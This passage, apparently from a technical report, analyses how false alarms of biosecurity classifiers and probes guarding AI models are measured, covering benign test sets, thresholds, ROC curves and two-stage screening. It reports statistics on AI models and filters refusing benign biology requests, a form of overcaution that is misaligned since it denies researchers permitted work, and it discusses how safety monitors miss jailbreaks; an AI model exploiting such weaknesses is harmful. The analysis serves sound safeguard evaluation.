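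This rule is more likely to cut off long benign answers than short ones. Suppose that each token in a benign answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a falsely high score, independently of the others. An answer of 600 tokens, about the average in a sample of traffic from Anthropic's Claude.ai, then has a 0.6% chance of being cut off. A detailed protocol of 3,000 tokens has a 3% chance, even though no part of it is more suspicious. In practice, errors on neighbouring tokens probably occur together, which would weaken the effect.

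Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier with this rule in mind. At the start of training, each token's score counts separately, which keeps the process stable. Training then shifts gradually to the running maximum, so that a single high score anywhere in a harmless text counts as a mistake. They report that this improved performance. They also found the input classifier's method of giving a verdict more accurate for answers too, but kept the token-by-token design because it made live screening simpler.

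Training on whole-answer labels also causes a problem at the beginning of a text. Two answers may open with the same paragraph on preparing a sterile medium, then continue with a harmless strain in one and restricted material in the other. Because one answer is labeled "harmless" and the other "harmful", the best prediction for the shared opening is a 50% probability of "harmful", even though nothing in it is dangerous. Ordinary laboratory preparation is prone to this problem because many different protocols share the same steps.

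### Averaging the scores

Anthropic's successor system deals with both problems. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the internal activity of the model writing the answer. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses activity the model has already computed. During training it averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens. Without averaging, Cunningham and colleagues write, one token with a falsely high score could flag an entire sequence.

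The averaging applies to logits, which are raw scores before conversion into probabilities. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, and negative logits to lower probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is 50% and that the tokens of a benign culture protocol have logits of −4, or about 2% each. One token, perhaps part of a bacterium's name, jumps to +5, or about 99%. Under the running maximum, that token stops the answer. The average over the 16 tokens is

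(15 × (−4) + 5) / 16 ≈ −3.4,

which corresponds to about 3%, so the answer continues. At least eight of the 16 tokens would have to jump to +5 before the average passed the threshold.

Averaging removes isolated spikes, but it can't correct a sustained mistake. If the probe gives high scores to a whole paragraph on diagnosing *Staphylococcus* infections, the average will be high too. In live use, the probe uses a running average instead of the 16-token window. This gives recent tokens more weight and is easier to compute, but works on the same principle.

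Because harmful and harmless answers can open the same way, the team changed how much each token counts during training. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless now carry very little weight, so the probe can give a low score to the preparation of a medium with little penalty, even if the answer later turns harmful. Tokens in a harmless answer that the probe confidently scores as harmful carry a lot of weight.

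Each of the two changes reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. As with the harmless rules, the team compared versions at a fixed refusal rate, here 0.1% of conversations in the public WildChat collection. The comparison therefore shows the reduction in missed hazards but does not isolate how many false alarms averaging prevents.

One weakness of the probe was that it flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In the finished system, it passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second, more capable classifier instead of blocking requests on its own, and the final score combines the two with nearly equal weights. Like the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, the probe is a first stage, so a false alarm adds only some computation if the second stage corrects it.

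Cunningham and colleagues also changed the classifier to score the question and answer together. The 2025 output classifier scored the answer without the question. An answer that begins "add one colony to the broth and shake overnight" may never name the organism, because the student already named it when asking. Anthropic made this change to catch disguised requests, but refusals on real traffic also fell, from 0.073% with the older design to 0.038% with the first version of the new one. The two systems were used with different models, so the added context may not explain the whole difference.

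## How false alarms are counted on benign examples

A refusal rate for real traffic averages over everyone who uses a service, most of whom never ask about laboratory work. A student who does ask may be refused much more often. The false positive rate therefore depends heavily on which benign examples the tester chooses.

### Where the benign examples come from

A random sample of user traffic gives the most realistic mix of requests. However, only the company has access to it, usually nobody has checked which conversations are benign, and specialised subjects barely appear. If biology makes up 1% of traffic, a sample of 5,000 conversations contains about 50 on biology.

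Outsiders can repeat a measurement made on public chat logs. One such log, WildChat, holds about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT, and a tester can pick out those on a given subject. Developers also use WildChat to set their thresholds, which makes it less useful as a test. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, so they chose that rate rather than measuring it.

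Some testers write prompts that only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes two general collections of such prompts. XSTest has 250 handwritten prompts in ten categories, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. Both test whether a model or filter reacts to alarming words. Because they cover many kinds of harm, a biology filter can do well on them and still block laboratory work. Quan and colleagues found that their biomedical filter caused no extra refusals on XSTest, which is unsurprising for a filter that looks for toxin design.

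Exam questions have a known subject and difficulty, and they are almost certainly benign. But most ask for a fact or a calculation, so a filter that reacts to step-by-step instructions could let every exam question through and still block a benign culture protocol.

Specialists can write the kinds of requests that exams leave out. The 144 benign prompts that Marshall and colleagues wrote for BioTIER include laboratory troubleshooting and harmless questions near the boundary, but the mix may not match what users ask. RefusalBench builds its prompts from templates. Each of its 47 protein-design tasks has three versions that differ only in the target protein, which ranges from a human protein with no biosecurity annotation to one from a tightly controlled organism. If refusals rise between versions, the target is probably the reason.

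Tasks taken from published research, such as the 61 in BioSecBench-Refusal, come closest to professional work. Most include data files, and an AI agent has to complete several steps, so a single refusal can make the whole task fail. Because many of these tasks are dual-use, Wintermute and colleagues treat the refusal rate on them as a measure of strictness, not of error.

The measured false alarm rate can vary widely with the set of benign prompts used. Claude Opus 4.7 and its filters together refused about 21% of the prompts labeled benign in BioTIER (2026), which covers biology broadly, and 76.6% of those in RefusalBench (2026), which covers only protein design.

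A set of benign examples can also favour one classifier over another. Quan and colleagues' filter blocked 1.0% of a set of benign protein requests, while Llama Guard 3, a general-purpose safety classifier, blocked 11.3%. Their filter had an advantage because it was trained on similar requests, and it would not have that advantage on a set of culture protocols.

### One classifier, four results

The choice of benign examples can change the false-positive rate considerably, as tests of Anthropic's January 2025 chemical-weapons classifier show. Sharma and colleagues ran the classifier on four sets of benign or mostly benign text. Two of them were MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search.

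| Set | What the team counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Increase in refusals compared with the unguarded model | 0.38 percentage points |
| 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry | Extra blocks where the model had not refused | 3.4% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | False positives | 1.50% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | False positives | 26.05% |

The classifier was 17 times as likely to flag a GPQA chemistry question as an MMLU chemistry question, although both are harmless. Among classifiers that were equally good at stopping attacks, larger ones generally had lower false positive rates on both exams.

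All four results concern chemistry in early 2025 and should not be read as rates for today's biology filters. Anthropic's main figure for biology in 2026 is a relative reduction. It reported that its August revision cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%. That would lower a rate of 20% to 3%, or 2% to 0.3%, so a student cannot work out from this figure alone how often a question about LB broth will trigger a fallback.

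The results also measure slightly different things. In the WildChat test, the model itself refused 3.6% of the queries, and the 3.4% counts only the queries that the classifiers blocked among the rest. The classifiers may also have flagged some of the queries that the model refused, so their own flag rate was between about 3.4% and 7%.

### Dilution

An overall rate can stay very low while a small group of users has a bad experience. Suppose that 1% of a company's traffic is about biology and that its filter wrongly blocks 20% of those requests and nothing else. The overall refusal rate rises by

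0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002,

or 0.2 percentage points. The company could accurately report an increase of 0.2 points while one in five biology requests failed.

Frequent false alarms are even easier to miss on more specialised subjects. Cunningham and colleagues report that their finished system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. If questions about growing microbes made up 0.1% of that traffic, the system could have flagged half of them and nothing else, and still produced the same overall figure. There is no sign that this happened, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out.

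The chemistry results are similarly uncertain. If chemistry conversations were blocked at the WildChat rate of 3.4%, they would have to make up about 11% of Claude.ai traffic to account for the whole 0.38-point increase. That seems high for a general-purpose assistant. Either Claude.ai users ask harder chemistry questions than WildChat users, or some of the extra refusals were in conversations about other subjects, and only a breakdown by subject would settle which.

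### Repeated requests

A rate per request understates how often regular users run into the filter. If a filter wrongly blocks 5% of a biologist's requests, independently of one another, the chance of at least one block in 50 requests is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

At a rate of 1% per request, the chance is still about 40%.

False alarms are not independent across requests, because someone working on one organism keeps using the same vocabulary. In the extreme case, the filter blocks every request from 5% of biologists and none from the rest. The rate per request is still 5%, but those biologists can't use the system at all. The true pattern probably lies between independence and this extreme. A company could show where by publishing the share of users who meet at least one false alarm, along with the share of requests that are wrongly blocked.

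### How many examples are enough

A filter that passes every example in a small test may still have a high false positive rate. If the true rate is *p* and the examples are independent, the chance that none of *n* examples triggers a flag is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the true rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For more than about 30 examples, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

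| Benign examples, none blocked | A set of this size | Upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | One BioTIER theme | 39% |
| 12 | The two BioTIER themes closest to an overnight culture | 22% |
| 144 | All of BioTIER's benign prompts | 2% |
| 5,000 | Anthropic's sample of Claude.ai conversations | 0.06% |

A perfect score on all 144 BioTIER prompts would be good evidence about benign biology in general. But a perfect score on the 12 prompts closest to the student's question would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate above one in five on questions like it.

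The upper bound on the false-alarm rate comes out too low when near-copies are counted as independent examples. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested a rule-based program that screens genome-editing plans, and the program refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are counted as independent, the upper bound is 1.03%. But all 288 came from three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of the gene. Counting only the three templates raises the bound to 63.2%. Similarly, 300 copies of an overnight culture protocol that differ only in strain name would be worth little more than one example.

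Running the same prompt many times shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but it doesn't add different questions. Marshall and colleagues ran each BioTIER prompt ten times, but their benign set still contains only 144 different questions. Weidener and colleagues had a related difficulty when they estimated how much higher the odds of refusal were for Anthropic's models than for others. Their 95% interval was about 15 to 30 times when they allowed for similar answers to the same prompt, but 6 to 78 times when they allowed for similar answers from the same model instead.

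Small counts also make low rates imprecise. The increase of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations is only 19 conversations. If all 19 were extra blocks, a 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.2% to 0.6%. Any random variation in the model's own refusals between the two measurements would add to that uncertainty.

### Flags on unlabelled text

Counting false positives requires knowing which texts are benign. If nobody has labelled the traffic, a tester can measure only the flag rate, which mixes false alarms with correct detections. Cunningham and colleagues call their 0.05% both a "refusal rate" and a "flag rate". The second term is more accurate, because they ran the system on live conversations and did not sort the flagged ones into false alarms and correct detections. In a million conversations, 0.05% is 500 flags. If 100 of those flags were correct, the other 400 were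 false alarms and the false positive rate was about 0.04%.

Nearly all traffic is benign, so the overall flag rate is a reasonable upper limit on the false positive rate. Within a single subject, the gap between the two rates can be larger. To assemble the WildChat chemistry set, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each conversation requested chemistry information, and kept those classified as such with at least 99% confidence. They did not have the model check whether the request was harmless, and their list of chemistry topics included buying chemicals. Some of the 3.4% may therefore have been blocked correctly.

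A set labelled benign can contain mislabelled prompts, and even a few can distort a low false positive rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts labelled benign are in fact restricted. A good classifier flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 of the other 990. The tester reports 14 false positives in 1,000, or 1.4%, when the true rate is about 0.5%. A worse classifier that wrongly flagged the same 5 prompts but missed all 10 restricted ones would get a better score, 0.5%.

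The label also has to match the policy of the company being tested. RefusalBench labels a prompt benign if the target is a human protein without a biosecurity flag in a public database. That rule is clear and easy to repeat, but a company may restrict some kinds of protein design whatever the target. RefusalBench would then count a refusal as a false positive even though it followed the company's policy.

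Companies do not always use the term "false positive" consistently. In its August announcement on biology, Anthropic applied it to some blocks inside the safety margin. For the cybersecurity safeguards on a later model, Fable 5.1, it defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block" and mentioned the deliberately wide safety margin separately. Under the narrower definition, a company could widen its margin and block more harmless requests without reporting more false positives.

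### Which layer refused

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports very low rates of over-refusal in areas such as user wellbeing and the company's usage policy. Anthropic nevertheless released the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The low rates describe the model's own answers, while separate classifiers act on biology and chemistry topics. The rates therefore don't measure how often the whole service blocks benign questions like the student's.

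A useful test counts blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. On the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of attempts with GPT-5.5, and the model refused another 4%. Because the filter acts first, the model could refuse only the remaining 60% of attempts, and it refused about 7% of those (4 / 60). Without the filter, it might also have refused some of the blocked 40%.

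Wintermute and colleagues identified filter blocks on Claude models by the stop reason "refusal". That method would not distinguish filter blocks from model refusals on Fable 5, which returns the same stop reason for both.

### Graders and missing answers

Software can count filter blocks from error codes, but deciding whether a model refused requires reading its answer. In most large tests, other language models do this. Marshall and colleagues used three, which judged whether each answer contained the specific information requested, with disagreements settled by majority vote. The graders counted an answer with warnings as an answer, and generic information in place of the requested details as a refusal. All three agreed on about 96% of answers. The disagreements on the other 4% were not necessarily errors, but they matter when most of the models tested refuse less than 2% of benign prompts.

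The definition of refusal can affect the false-positive rate more than grading errors do. Weidener and colleagues graded answers on a five-step scale, which included a category for partial answers with explicit hedging. Across their models, the refusal rate on benign prompts was 20.0% when partial answers were excluded and 38.0% when they were counted as refusals. The higher figure may better reflect the experience of a researcher who receives only part of a protocol.

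RefusalBench also used three graders, and all three chose different labels for about 2% of the answers. In those cases, the final label was the most restrictive of the three. It was nearly always some form of refusal or non-answer, so Weidener and colleagues conclude that the graders disagreed about the type of refusal and not about whether the model had refused. But the tie-breaking rule could have produced this pattern by itself, because only two of the five labels count as answering, and any three different labels therefore include at least one that does not. The graders may also have disagreed about whether the model had refused, though these cases can change the overall rate by at most about two percentage points.

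Tests also handle missing answers differently. BioTIER counts an empty answer as a refusal if the model's reasoning is also unavailable. Wintermute and colleagues counted runs with no usable output, about 10% of all their runs, as not blocked. The same technical fault would therefore raise the refusal rate in BioTIER and lower it in Wintermute and colleagues' test.

Ali and colleagues asked several language models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous, including 100 benign ones. They reported refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on only 82 of the benign sequences and flagged none of them. Its false positive rate was 0% among the sequences it judged, or 18% across all 100 if each missing verdict counts as a flag.

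### Filters that change between tests

A company can retrain or adjust a filter without changing the model's name. Marshall and colleagues repeated their tests on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first round. In the first round, none of the refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came from a provider filter, but by July almost all did. Its refusal rate on benign prompts barely changed, so someone who tracked only that rate would have missed the shift.

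The same thing can happen in the middle of a study. In an earlier run by Ali and colleagues, the provider's filter blocked the requests to Claude Opus outright, so there was nothing to score. Comparisons between models should therefore use tests from the same period. A rate from June 2026, when Fable 5 still had its original biology classifier, would be out of date by the end of August.

### What a published rate should state

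*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, Sudarshan and Righetti's report for the research organisation GovAI, addresses several of these problems. It recommends shared benchmarks and separate results for each major deployment, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards on different platforms or to different groups of users. It also recommends that companies explain how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge. Sudarshan and Righetti do not present this as a complete scheme, and they point out that current evaluations focus on the model and often leave out access controls and monitoring after release.

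To interpret a single false positive rate, a reader needs to know:

- which written rule defines "benign", and whether blocks inside the safety margin count as errors;
- where the examples came from, who checked the labels, and how many different examples there were;
- the rate for each subject, with an uncertainty interval;
- whether the figure covers the provider filter, the model or both, and whether it is a total or an increase;
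- whether it counts requests, conversations or users;
- which version, platform and level of access the tester used, and on what date.

A company could report all of this in a few lines, as in this hypothetical statement: "On 2 November, the biology filter on the public version of Model A flagged 12 of 2,000 different benign laboratory questions (0.6%, 95% interval 0.3% to 1.0%). Among the 300 questions about growing harmless bacteria, it flagged 9 (3%, interval 1.4% to 5.6%). Two microbiologists checked every question against the published rule. Blocks inside the safety margin count as errors. These figures exclude refusals by the model." The company should also report the share of restricted requests that the filter missed at the same threshold, because flagging less would lower the false-alarm rates.

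## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed hazards

A classifier produces a score, and its developers decide how high the score must be for the system to block a text. Suppose a harmless culture protocol scores 0.30, a restricted request scores 0.45, and a hospital technician's benign question about *Staphylococcus* scores 0.55. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the technician's question and misses the restricted request. Lowering it to 0.4 blocks both, and raising it to 0.6 lets everything through. No threshold gets all three right, because the classifier scored the technician's question above the restricted request.

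### Three levels of strictness

In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, Meng and Zhang (2025) show the tradeoff between false alarms and missed hazards in a small biology test. They ran a guardrail on a small open model with 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts. The guardrail looked for virus-related keywords and close matches to them. Its three levels used a short list (L1), a human-selected list of biosafety terms (L2), and a comprehensive list (L3). Lengthening the list has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a prompt.

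| Level | Harmful prompts caught | False negative rate | Safe prompts blocked | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 30 | 57% | 1 of 30 | 3% | 93% |
| L2 | 18 of 30 | 40% | 2 of 30 | 7% | 90% |
| L3 | 22 of 30 | 27% | 13 of 30 | 43% | 63% |

Going from L1 to L2 caught five more harmful prompts and added one false alarm, while going from L2 to L3 caught four more and added 11 false alarms. Meng and Zhang consider L2 the best balance, although it missed two in five harmful prompts.

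With only 30 safe prompts, a 95% interval for L2's false positive rate runs from about 1% to 22%, so its difference from L1 could easily be due to chance. The increase at L3 is too large for that. Meng and Zhang also used the three lists to clean a collection of published coronavirus papers. L1 removed 0.46% of the records, L2 removed 20.87%, and L3, the longest list, removed 70.40%.

### The ROC curve

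A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every possible threshold. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate, and the vertical axis is the share of restricted texts caught, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. A threshold too high for any text to reach gives no false alarms and no detections, which is the bottom left corner of the plot. A threshold of zero flags everything, which is the top right corner. Meng and Zhang's three levels would fall at a 3% false positive rate with 43% of restricted texts caught, 7% with 60%, and 43% with 73%, on a curve that climbs steeply and then flattens.

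A classifier that scored texts at random would flag the same share of benign and restricted texts at any threshold, so its curve would be the diagonal. The area under the curve summarises how far a classifier's curve rises above that diagonal. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The area also equals the probability that a randomly chosen restricted text scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

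Quan and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.998 for their biomedical classifier, which means that if one harmful and one benign prompt are picked at random, the benign one scores higher about two times in 1,000. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier caught 624 of 631 toxin-design prompts and blocked 3 of 300 benign protein requests. In cross-validation, 97.7% of the benign requests scored below 0.1, so lowering the threshold to 0.1 would have flagged about seven of the 300.

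A filter with an area this close to 1 can still be unusable in a public service. The area covers the whole curve, but a company needs the filter to work at the far left, where false positive rates are small fractions of a percent. At a rate of 1%, a filter would wrongly block 100,000 of 10 million benign requests. A test with 300 benign prompts cannot measure performance at the far left edge, because a single false alarm is already 0.33%.

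Some screens give a verdict without a score, so each has one point on the chart and no curve. Ali and colleagues asked five general-purpose models to judge protein sequences, using stand-ins for toxins as the hazardous set:

- DeepSeek-v4-flash caught 78% of the hazardous sequences and flagged 18% of the benign ones.
- Claude Opus 4.8 caught 38% and flagged none of the benign ones.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 1% of each, which is no better than chance.
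- Claude Sonnet 5 caught 5% and Qwen3-next-80b caught 2%, and neither flagged anything benign.

DeepSeek's model may be the better judge, or it may just be quicker to call a sequence dangerous, and one data point per model is not enough to tell which. The rates also cover only the sequences that a model agreed to judge, and Opus judged only 29 of the 100 hazardous ones.

### Moving along the curve or raising it

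When developers change only the threshold, one error rate falls as the other rises. A better classifier can produce fewer false alarms without missing more hazards. If a company reports only a fall in false alarms, it may have built a better classifier or just raised the threshold, which takes no research.

A lower false positive rate can come from a better classifier or from a threshold that flags fewer protocols. Telling which requires both error rates, or a comparison that holds one of them fixed. Sharma and colleagues found lower false positive rates for larger classifiers, and this is a real improvement because the classifiers they compared were equally resistant to attack.

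Anthropic says its August 2026 retraining of the Fable 5 biology classifier made it better at telling benign from dual-use questions and also moved its boundary towards permissiveness. Anthropic checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish miss rates from before and after the change. It is therefore unclear how much of the 85% fall in fallbacks came from better discrimination and how much from the more permissive boundary.

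### Anthropic's rule for choosing a threshold

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues published the rule they had used for their chemical-weapons classifiers. The system had one threshold for requests and another for answers. The team tried many combinations of the two and discarded any that broke one of three limits:

- on WildChat conversations with several turns, false positives could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points compared with the unguarded model;
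- on single-turn WildChat queries, the total false positive rate could be at most 5%;
- on OR-Bench, the collection of prompts that only look harmful, false positives could rise by at most 5 percentage points.

The rule sets three caps on false alarms and, from the combinations that meet them, selects the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It does not limit the miss rate. Because the caps apply to general conversation and to many kinds of sensitive prompt, a classifier could meet all three and still block a large share of laboratory questions.

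Meng and Zhang also propose choosing thresholds under a cap on false positives. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. They studied hacking, where dangerous requests closely resemble common defensive work. Unlike a fixed cap, a weighted sum lets a developer accept a few more false alarms in return for many more detections, though someone still has to choose the weights.

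### What happened to refusal rates

Anthropic has published several rates for its classifiers since 2025. Because these rates measure different things, the very large fall and later rise they appear to show may not be real.

| System | Restricted subjects | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
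| Improved version | The same | About 1.74% | False positives on Claude.ai traffic |
| Chemistry classifier | Chemical weapons | 0.38 points | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model, in 5,000 conversations |
| System of January 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% | Queries flagged in live traffic |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying of the model | Under 5% | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered |

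The fall in false alarms from 44% to 1.74% is the most informative comparison because both versions covered the same subjects on the same service. The prototype was strict because Sharma and colleagues built it to withstand a public contest in which outsiders tried to break it. On a sample of the questions from that contest, the improved version also let fewer attacks succeed. Changing a threshold could not have reduced both kinds of error. However, the contestants had aimed their attacks at the prototype, so fresh attacks on the improved version might have worked better.

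The 0.38-point figure comes from a classifier with a much narrower rule, which did not call for blocking biology, so some of the difference from 1.74% is probably due to covering fewer subjects.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the change an 87% drop. The newer system covered more subjects, which makes the drop more impressive. But the 0.38 points came from a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 0.4% of eight-query conversations would contain one, so the change of unit could in principle account for the whole gap.

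The summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas the paper counts flags on all queries, harmless or not.

In a closer comparison from the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the final system refused 0.050%, about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused only 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system was the hardest to break, with 0.005 serious vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts, compared with about 0.009 for the intermediate designs. This may be partly because it was slightly stricter, but the systems also guarded different models.

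The rate for Fable 5 went up largely because Anthropic chose to block more, sending most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also counted sessions, which can contain many requests, and included safeguards against hacking and against copying the model's abilities to train a competitor. The figure therefore does not show that classifiers became a hundred times worse in five months.

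### Screening in two stages

Classifiers that use more compute make fewer mistakes, but running one on every conversation takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used two classifiers in sequence. The first uses less compute and screens every conversation, and the second examines only those the first has flagged. A false alarm at the first stage takes some extra compute, but the user doesn't notice it unless the second stage also flags the conversation.

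In the first version of this design, the first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the better second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. The whole system refused 0.036% of traffic. Out of 10 million exchanges, the second stage would therefore receive about one million and refuse 3,600, clearing more than 99% of them. If the first stage had blocked exchanges on its own at the same setting, it would have stopped about one in ten.

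The first stage's threshold has to be low because any restricted request it misses never reaches the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage instead checks only whether the content relates to biology, and sends anything that does to a classifier that uses more compute. A protocol for an overnight *E. coli* culture would correctly go to the second stage every time.

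This arrangement has the opposite effect to stacking several filters that can each block. Both classifiers have to flag a request before the system blocks it, which removes false alarms but adds misses. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for finding weaknesses in computer systems, works through the arithmetic. Suppose 5% of items are real problems. The first stage catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 30% of the rest, and the second stage catches 85% and wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

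share caught = 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%

false positive rate = 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%.

Precision rises from 14% to 57%, but the share of real problems caught falls from 90% to 76.5%.

The independence assumption is often wrong. Two classifiers from the same model family tend to fail on the same texts, so the second stage confirms the first stage's mistakes. If both have learned to associate "inoculate" and "incubate" with weapons, both will flag a benign culture protocol. *Agentic Security* recommends a second stage that differs in some important way, such as using a model from another company or a different type of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, which reads the answering model's internal activity, agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. They measured this on attacks, though, so it is only indirect evidence about shared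 false alarms on benign biology.

Google DeepMind's version uses two thresholds on the first stage. Inputs with low scores pass, those with very high scores are blocked, and only those in between go to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that consulting the language model on about 8% of inputs gave a lower error rate than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. This saves computation on obvious cases, but a benign input that the first stage wrongly scores very high is refused without review by the language model.

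### Why most flags are still wrong

Precision stays low even at Anthropic's published rates of 0.38% and 0.05% if restricted requests are rare. Suppose both figures are false positive rates per request. Suppose also that a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them restricted, and the filter catches 95 of those 100.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Restricted requests caught | Precision |
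|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | About 38,000 | 95 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | About 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |

At the lower rate, the filter wrongly flags about 53 people for each restricted request it catches. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

A flag is therefore poor evidence against a user. On these numbers, a company that suspended every flagged account would be wrong at least 98% of the time. Switching flagged users to a weaker model is more proportionate.

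The same arithmetic applies to Meng and Zhang's results. Their L2 guardrail had a precision of 90% because half of their prompts were harmful. If one request in 100,000 were restricted and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 0.009%.

### Putting a price on each error

If a developer knew how much each error cost, it could calculate the best threshold. The expected cost per request is

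*p* × FNR × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × FPR × cost of a false alarm,

where *p* is the share of requests that are restricted, FNR is the false negative rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold shrinks the first term and enlarges the second.

Suppose that a classifier catches 95 of the 100 restricted requests with 5,000 false alarms, and that a lower threshold would catch 98 with 38,000. The change prevents three misses and adds 33,000 false alarms. It pays only if

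3 × cost of a miss > 33,000 × cost of a false alarm,

so a miss has to cost more than 11,000 times as much as a false alarm.

The curve gets flatter as the threshold falls, so each step usually adds more false alarms per additional hazard caught. For Meng and Zhang's guardrail, with one request in 100,000 restricted, moving from L1 to L2 would be worthwhile if a miss were about 20,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. Moving from L2 to L3 would be worthwhile if a miss were about 275,000 times as harmful.

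The formula also explains why cautious developers choose low thresholds. If a score were the true probability that a text is restricted, a threshold of 0.5 would be right only if a miss and a false alarm were equally harmful. If a miss were 11,000 times as harmful, the system should flag any text with more than about a 0.009% chance of being restricted. Real scores are rarely true probabilities, partly because developers train classifiers on a much higher proportion of restricted text than the classifiers will see in use. A threshold's numerical value is therefore a poor guide to how strict a filter is.

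In some businesses, the costs are easy to estimate. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a language model's draft replies to customers. A mistake that reaches a customer costs $50, and having a senior employee check a correct draft costs $0.42, so a miss costs 119 times as much as a false alarm. When 2% of drafts had mistakes, the cheapest option was a single detector with a high threshold. Adding a second, noisier detector lost money at that rate, but was the best option when 20% of drafts had mistakes. With the same costs per error, the right degree of strictness depended on how common mistakes were.

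### What nobody knows

For biological weapons, developers know neither *p* nor how much harm a miss would cause. They can't count the restricted requests their filter missed, and many of the requests it flagged are ambiguous. In the table, the two thresholds stay the same, catching 95% or 98% of restricted requests, and only the number of those requests changes.

| Restricted requests in 10 million | A miss must cost this many times as much as a false alarm |
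|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 |
| 100 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 110 |

The harm from a miss is even less certain. Anthropic calls misuse in biology potentially catastrophic, but it has not published an estimate of the harm in money or lives. Most misses would presumably lead to nothing, because the person is only curious or fails in the laboratory. Suppose that a false alarm costs $1 of somebody's time, and that one miss in a million contributes to an attack that does $100 billion of damage. The average miss then costs $100,000, and the lower threshold is well worth having. If the chance is instead one in 100 million, the average miss costs $1,000, and the lower threshold is not worth having. No one has data that could distinguish between those two probabilities.

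The harm from a false alarm is also uncertain. A student loses almost nothing if the fallback, a weaker model, answers well, but a blocked vaccine researcher may lose weeks, and patients bear some of that loss. A fallback therefore justifies a lower threshold than outright refusal does, but only for people the weaker model can help.

The formula also assumes that every miss does the same harm, but an attacker who needs help with many steps gains little from one answer. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which each step succeeds 95% of the time with detailed help and 50% of the time with partial help. An attacker facing the classifiers gets detailed help on 60% of steps and partial help on the rest, so the average chance of success is 77% per step. The chance of completing ten steps falls from about 60% to 7%, and over 50 steps they calculate a reduction of roughly 100,000-fold. They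 present the model only as an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and people can recover from mistakes. If it is roughly right, a filter that misses some requests can still prevent most of the harm, and the last few detections may prevent less harm than the first.

A developer without these numbers still has to set a threshold. They can cap false positives at 0.5% or 0.1% without stating how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the cap they choose implies a ratio between the two harms.

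Screening should be more cautious for more capable models, because a harmful request that it misses can do more damage. Anthropic gave this reason in September 2026 for a wider safety margin around hacking on Fable 5.1. In biology, it judged, with some uncertainty, that the new model still could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, and it kept Fable 5's safeguards.

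## What tests on benign biology have found

In tests published in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused at most about 2% of one set of benign biology questions, 44% of a set of routine research tasks, and 58% of a set of benign protein-design prompts. All three figures include both the model's refusals and blocks by a provider filter. The sets contain very different kinds of requests, which explains much of the disagreement about how common false alarms are.

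### Short questions

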